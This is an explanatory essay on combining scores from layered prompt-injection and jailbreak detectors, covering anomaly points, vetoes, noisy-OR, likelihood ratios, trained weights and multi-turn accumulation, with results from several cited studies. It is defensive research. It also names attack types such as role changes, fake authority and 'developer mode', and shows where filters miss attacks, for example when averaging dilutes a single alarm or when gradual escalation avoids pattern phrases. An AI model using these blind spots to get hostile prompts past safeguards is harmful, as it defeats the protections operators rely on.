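According to the Core Rule Set's *Anomaly Scoring* page, a critical match scores 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. At the recommended request threshold of 5, one critical match is enough to block a request, and so are two warnings, or a warning and a notice.

The critical rules keep their veto because the total is a sum, not an average. A rule that doesn't match adds 0, so a critical match still scores 5 after the maintainers add a hundred more rules. In an equally weighted average, each new layer would reduce the influence of all the others.

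Any sum like this is also a weighted average with a very low threshold. If 60 rules are worth 5 points each, dividing by the total of 300 turns the threshold of 5 into about 0.017. A threshold that low would be useless for layers with graded scores, since even the harmless prompt C averages 0.30. The low threshold can work for the rule set because a request that matches no rules scores exactly 0.

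The example gateway could copy this by converting risk scores into points. Suppose a score of at least 0.9 adds 5 points, a score from 0.5 up to 0.9 adds 2, and anything lower adds none. With a threshold of 5 points, the gateway blocks prompt A, which gets 5, and prompt B, which gets 8. It allows prompt C, which gets 0, because the conversion removes the low background scores that made C's average higher than A's.

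The maintainers warn against raising the threshold. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so a real attack of that type can easily score 15 or 20. A rare attack on the web protocol may match only one rule and score 5. At a threshold of 7, another rule must also match before the attack is blocked, and at 10 there must be a second critical match or several lesser ones. A higher threshold is therefore most harmful when only one rule matches the attack, and so is averaging. The maintainers criticise firewall vendors, including Cloudflare, for setting much higher defaults. They accept a high threshold only temporarily. Some operators start a new installation at 10,000 and lower the threshold gradually as they correct false positives.

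But adding rules can force the threshold up. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) tested the standard points on 5,000 SQL injections and 5,000 harmless database queries. At a 1% false-positive rate, the points caught 92.5% of the attacks with the 20 rules that are active by default, but 68.6% with all 60 SQL injection rules active. The extra rules also match harmless queries, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%.

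The rule set also has an early blocking option, which is off by default. The firewall normally checks a request's headers and body before it decides. With early blocking, it also compares the total score with the threshold after checking the headers, and if the score is already high enough, it blocks the request without inspecting the body. This saves work but hides any alerts the body would have raised, including false positives. When an operator corrects a header rule that wrongly blocked a request, the same request goes on to the body checks and may trigger false alarms that nobody had seen before. A prompt gateway with early blocking has the same problem. After someone fixes a faulty pattern rule, the trained classifier may block the same harmless prompts.

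### Combining the example gateway's scores

An operator who accepts the arguments for both basic rules would want to block A and B but allow C. Several rules can do this with suitable settings.

| Rule | A | B | C | Threshold | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for high and middling scores | 5 | 8 | 0 | 5 | A, B |
| Classifier veto, average of other layers | Veto | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | A, B |
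| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.5 | A, B |
| Noisy-OR | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.5 | A, B, C |
| Noisy-OR, later scores halved | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.7 | A, B |
| Sum of log likelihood ratios | 4.7 | 4.4 | 0 | 4 | A, B |
| Trained weights | 4.07 | 4.20 | 2.10 | 3 | A, B |

These settings suit three invented prompts. They show what each rule can do, but measuring how well it works would require real traffic.

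### A veto for some layers and an average for the rest

The simplest combination gives a veto only to layers that rarely flag harmless prompts. The gateway blocks a prompt if one of those layers reaches its own threshold, or if the remaining layers' average score reaches the shared threshold. If the trained classifier has the veto, it blocks A. The other three layers then average 0.60 on B and 0.30 on C.

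The result depends on which layer has the veto. If the pattern rules had it instead, the other three layers would average 0.36 on A, and the gateway would let A through. When only an averaged layer recognises an attack, low scores from the other averaged layers can still bring the average down enough to let the attack through.

To choose the veto layers, an operator needs many harmless prompts but no attacks. If a layer flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.1%. The veto and the average both produce false blocks, so the operator has to divide the total allowed rate between them. A 1% limit, for example, could be split into 0.2% for the veto and 0.8% for the average.

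Gosmar and Dahl tried a similar rule on their 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages between AI agents. Two of their four text patterns could each flag a message alone, and a language model decided on all other messages. One of the two patterns matches requests for sensitive files, and the other matches attempts to switch on a "developer mode". They chose these two by reading the patterns, before counting any matches.

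| Rule | Attacks caught, Gemma 4 | False alarms, Gemma 4 | Attacks caught, Qwen3 | False alarms, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 419 | 57 | 217 | 11 |
| Any component can flag | 419 | 84 | 276 | 58 |
| Two patterns can flag, model decides the rest | 419 | 57 | 232 | 23 |
| Majority of patterns, behaviour check and model | 158 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Patterns and model must agree | 130 | 23 | 99 | 3 |

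With Gemma 4, the restricted veto removed all 27 false alarms that the patterns had added. It caught no more attacks than the model alone, but the two patterns settled 89 of the 1,000 messages without a call to the model. A majority vote did badly because the patterns missed every attack of medium or high difficulty, so the model was usually outvoted.

With Qwen3, the two patterns caught 15 more attacks than the model alone and raised 12 more false alarms. Letting every component flag messages caught 59 more attacks and raised 47 more false alarms. Although the two patterns were chosen for their precision, they raised about as many false alarms per extra attack caught as the full set did. Many of the harmless messages deliberately contained suspicious phrases, which made false alarms more likely. Even so, an operator should measure a layer's false alarms before giving it a veto.

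Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, use a related rule to assess whether AI agents follow their instructions. They score an agent's record on several checks, with higher scores for better behaviour. The overall score is a weighted average, capped at the lowest score on any critical check. For risk scores, where high means dangerous, the equivalent is the greater of the weighted average and the highest score from any critical layer. This keeps the veto, but the veto and the average then share one threshold. If that threshold is 0.5, a middling score from one critical layer would be enough to block a prompt.

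Sharma and colleagues also warn that overlapping checks can penalise a single mistake twice. For example, an instruction not to call a tool and reply to the user in the same message can end up in two checks. Similarly, any rule that adds up evidence will count the same word twice if two prompt layers react to it.

### The maximum and noisy-OR

Taking the highest score is the same as letting any layer block, with one threshold shared by all layers. It blocks B in the table only because B's highest score, 0.60, is above the threshold of 0.5. A prompt that scored 0.60 on one layer and 0 on the others would also be blocked, so this rule keeps every veto but doesn't add up weak evidence.

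It also needs scores on a common scale. An operator can replace each score with the share of harmless prompts that score lower on that layer, which requires no labelled attacks. Bach and colleagues recommend taking the maximum of rescaled signals by default when labelled data are unavailable.

Noisy-OR does add up weak evidence. It treats each score as the probability of a separate danger and calculates the probability that at least one of them is real:

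1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

The result is never lower than the highest score, so one layer's alarm can't suffer dilution. Every additional score above 0 raises it, including the low scores that harmless prompts receive. For prompt C, the result is

1 − 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.76

At a threshold of 0.5, the gateway blocks the student's question. Four scores of 0.16 would be enough to block a prompt. A threshold of 0.9 would allow C and still block A and B, but the operator would have to raise it again when adding layers. With ten layers, a score of 0.21 from each would reach 0.9.

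Noisy-OR needs calibrated scores, but calibration isn't enough. If 1% of prompts are attacks, four calibrated layers with no information about a prompt should each give it a score of 1%. Noisy-OR combines those scores into 3.9%, although the correct probability is still 1%. The formula would be right only if each layer estimated the probability of a different kind of attack and those kinds occurred independently.

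Discounting unreliable alarms helped noisy-OR in Canale's intrusion-detection simulation. The version that did much better within a limit on false alarms divides each signal's score by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times its rule fires per day. A score of 0.8 counts as 0.73 if the rule fires once a day and 0.08 if it fires 90 times a day. Once the combined risk reaches 0.7, the system raises an alert if at least two signals support it or one has a weight of at least 0.5. The discount needs only a count of each rule's alarms in ordinary traffic. But a rule can also fire often because attacks have become common, and the formula then discounts correct alarms.

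Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, uses another discount in a detector for instructions hidden in job applicants' résumés. The strongest finding counts in full and each later one counts half. If r is the risk so far and w is the next finding's weight, the new risk is

r + w(1 − r)/2

For prompt C, the risk starts at 0.35 and rises to 0.45, 0.53 and 0.59. Barach labels a document malicious at 0.70 and suspicious at 0.30, so C would be suspicious. Ordinary noisy-OR would put it above 0.70.

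Barach intends the discount to stop weak signals alone from pushing a document to the top of the scale, but it only raises the number of signals needed. Seven findings of 0.3 reach 0.74 with the discount, whereas ordinary noisy-OR needs four to pass 0.70. The detector raised no false alarms on clean résumés, but the test used only 104 synthetic documents in total and didn't compare ways of combining the findings.

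### Likelihood ratios and trained weights

Adding log likelihood ratios lets each score count for as much as the evidence justifies. Suppose the classifier's 0.98 is 200 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless prompt, and each score of 0.05 has a ratio of 0.81. Prompt A's logarithms then add up to

5.30 − 3 × 0.21 ≈ 4.7

If each score of 0.60 has a ratio of 3, B's total is 4 × 1.10, or 4.4. If C's scores are equally common among attacks and harmless prompts, its total is 0.

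The rule needs labelled attacks as well as harmless prompts, and it gives B too high a total if the layers share errors.

It also doesn't guarantee a veto. If a layer rarely misses jailbreaks, its not flagging a prompt might have a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Three such layers that don't flag the prompt would reduce the classifier's ratio of 200 to 0.2, and the prompt would pass. That is the right decision for familiar jailbreaks, but with a new attack that those three layers can't recognise, their results would again dilute the classifier's warning.

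A trained combiner learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each layer's score, instead of estimating each layer's ratio separately. Logistic regression, the most common choice, multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. If it gave the classifier a weight of 4 and each other layer a weight of 1, prompts A, B and C would total 4.07, 4.20 and 2.10 before adding the constant. A threshold of 3 on these totals would separate A and B from C.

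Those weights help only when the high score comes from the classifier. If the pattern rules scored a prompt at 0.98 and the other layers each scored it at 0.05, the total would be 1.28, well below C's total. Logistic regression with non-negative weights makes the same decisions as some weighted average, so it has the same limits. No set of non-negative weights can block every prompt that gets a lone 0.98 from one of the four layers and still allow C.

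One solution is to give the combiner each layer's alarm as a separate yes-or-no input. It can learn a large weight for an alarm without also magnifying low background scores. Scano and colleagues did this for a firewall by training logistic regression on which rules had matched. With all the rules active and a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 99.4% of SQL injections, compared with 68.6% using the rules' standard points. With only the 20 default rules, learning the weights made no difference because the matches didn't contain enough information.

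Training used 20,000 attacks and 20,000 harmless queries, far more than most operators of a new prompt filter have. The test queries came from the same collection, so the results don't show how the learned weights would handle a new kind of injection. One version gave 18 rules a weight of 0, which means the firewall could drop them, but a rule that is useless on this sample might still be the only one to detect a rare attack.

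Some of the learned weights were negative because those rules matched legitimate queries more often than attacks. With a negative weight, an alarm makes a block less likely. *CRC-Screen* (2026), which screens synthetic DNA orders for hazards, combines three signals with logistic regression and requires that a stronger signal never lower the total. The developers fit the weights, remove the signal with the most negative weight, and repeat until no weight is negative.

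This restriction can lower recall when a higher score on a signal indicates lower risk. Bach and colleagues' learned combination did well on some attacks because it could use such signals. They conclude that learning helps when no single signal dominates and hurts otherwise. On direct harmful requests to one model, with the false-positive rate capped at 5%, learning reduced recall from 75.3% to 69.0%.

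### Peak + Accumulation

Corll designed Peak + Accumulation for attacks spread over several messages. It runs in a proxy, a program that inspects each request on its way to the model. It uses text patterns because calling another language model would add delay and cost.

The case against averaging starts with a short proof. Suppose every turn in a conversation scores s, and turn i has weight wᵢ. The weighted average is

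(w₁s + w₂s + … + wₙs) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) = s

Corll tested nine handwritten attacks using a weighted average that favours later turns. Five scored between 0.3 and 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7. A weighted average divides by the total weight, so twenty equally suspicious turns score the same as one.

Peak + Accumulation first scores each turn by adding the weights of the pattern categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. An attempt to change the model's role scores 0.5, for example, and a false claim of authority scores 0.3. The conversation's score is then

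peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + bonuses

The peak is the highest turn score, the match ratio is the share of turns that match any pattern, and the third term raises the score when matches span more than one category. A bonus of 0.2 applies when scores rise steadily over at least three turns, and a bonus of 0.7 applies when the user keeps resending nearly the same message. The total can't exceed 1, and the proxy blocks at 0.7.

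In one of Corll's examples, four turns score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with matches in two categories. The total is

0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.875

The proxy blocks this conversation, although no turn reaches 0.7 and an average weighted toward later turns would be only 0.23. Because the formula starts from the peak score, any turn that scores at least 0.7 still causes a block by itself.

The formula's 90.8% recall and 1.20% false-positive rate come from a test on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. Nearly all the harmless conversations were real exchanges with ChatGPT, and the 121 false blocks came from things like role-play and discussions of what AI can do. The attacks were much less realistic. Corll assembled all but nine handwritten ones from sentences in a collection of single jailbreak prompts, choosing ones in the categories the patterns look for. The recall figure therefore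 mainly measures how well the formula combines matches, not how often the patterns would recognise a real attack.

The settings also fit the test closely. When Corll raised the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Two pattern categories score 0.3, and adding 0.4 gives exactly the threshold of 0.7, so a group of similar attacks crossed it together. Corll describes choosing the settings on separate conversations, but the chart of those trials shows the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test, so the two sets may overlap.

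Of the 54 missed attacks, 39 used only categories with low weights and didn't match on every turn. The other 15 began with harmless turns, which lowered the match ratio. That ratio is an average over turns, so harmless turns still dilute it somewhat.

The formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which Corll left out of the main results. One contains conversations that move gradually towards harmful content in innocent language, and the other contains social engineering. Neither contains the phrases that the patterns recognise, so every score was 0 and no way of combining the scores could have helped.

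Corll's objection applies less directly to averaging over layers than to averaging over turns in a conversation. The arithmetic is the same, since four layers that each score B at 0.60 also average 0.60. But the number of layers is fixed, and the operator can set the threshold below 0.60 so that this agreement causes a block. A conversation can continue indefinitely, and each suspicious turn is new behaviour that an average fails to count. A low score from a second good detector is also evidence about the same text, whereas a harmless first message gives little reason to trust the fifth.

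The formula would also need a change before it could combine layers instead of turns. It counts any score above 0 as a match, and every layer gives prompt C a score above 0. Even without the category term, C would total 0.80 (0.35 + 0.45), and the gateway would block it. An operator would first have to decide how high a layer's score must be to count as a match. A system can also combine layers within each message and then accumulate the results across messages.

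### Routing uncertain prompts or learning to combine scores

Some systems combine detectors on only part of the traffic. Anthropic's production system averages its two detectors' scores only after the first detector raises an alarm. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* compared designs that treat uncertain prompts separately with designs that combine scores for every prompt.

The routing designs start with a classifier based on embeddings. It decides the clear cases, and prompts with middling scores go to a second model based on word frequencies and structural signals. The structural signals come from a points system in which an attempt to override earlier instructions scores 3.6, imitating a system message scores 3.1, and doing both adds extra points. The system deducts points when a prompt seems to discuss such attacks for teaching or research.

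Another version uses a small learned combiner for the uncertain prompts. A third applies logistic regression to every prompt, combining the structural signals with the output of RoBERTa, a language model the researchers had trained as an attack classifier. They kept the combiners simple to make their effects easier to interpret. They trained everything on 694 prompts, repeated this with three different splits of the data, and tested under four conditions.

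The table gives average recall at a 1% false-positive rate. In the third condition, the harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks by design. DeBERTa is another trained language model, used alone.

| Design | Familiar sources | New harmful requests | Injections and harmless lookalikes | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier alone | 51% | 19% | 1% | 6% |
| Uncertain prompts sent to second model | 6% | 8% | 1% | 2% |
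| Uncertain prompts sent to learned combiner | 10% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| RoBERTa alone | 55% | 44% | 11% | 10% |
| RoBERTa with structural signals | 56% | 46% | 28% | 12% |
| DeBERTa alone | 74% | 34% | 35% | 10% |

Sending uncertain prompts to a second model never improved on the embedding classifier alone at this false-positive rate, and usually did much worse. A likely reason is that the final list mixes scores from two models. If the second model gives some harmless prompts very high scores, the threshold has to rise for every prompt, including attacks the first model had already detected.

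On familiar sources, the learned combiner for uncertain prompts raised the usual summary measure, macro-F1, from 0.83 to 0.86, even though its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 51% to 10%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts. The study gives poor calibration as a possible cause but didn't measure it.

Adding structural signals to RoBERTa worked better, raising recall by one or two points in three conditions and by 17 points in the fourth, where the harmless prompts resembled attacks. DeBERTa alone still had higher recall than the combination in two of the four conditions.

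The results for familiar sources are very uncertain because that test had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate allowed no false alarms. The gain on lookalikes also depended on the false-positive limit. At a limit of 10%, RoBERTa alone caught 57% of those injections, and adding the structural signals reduced that to 53%.
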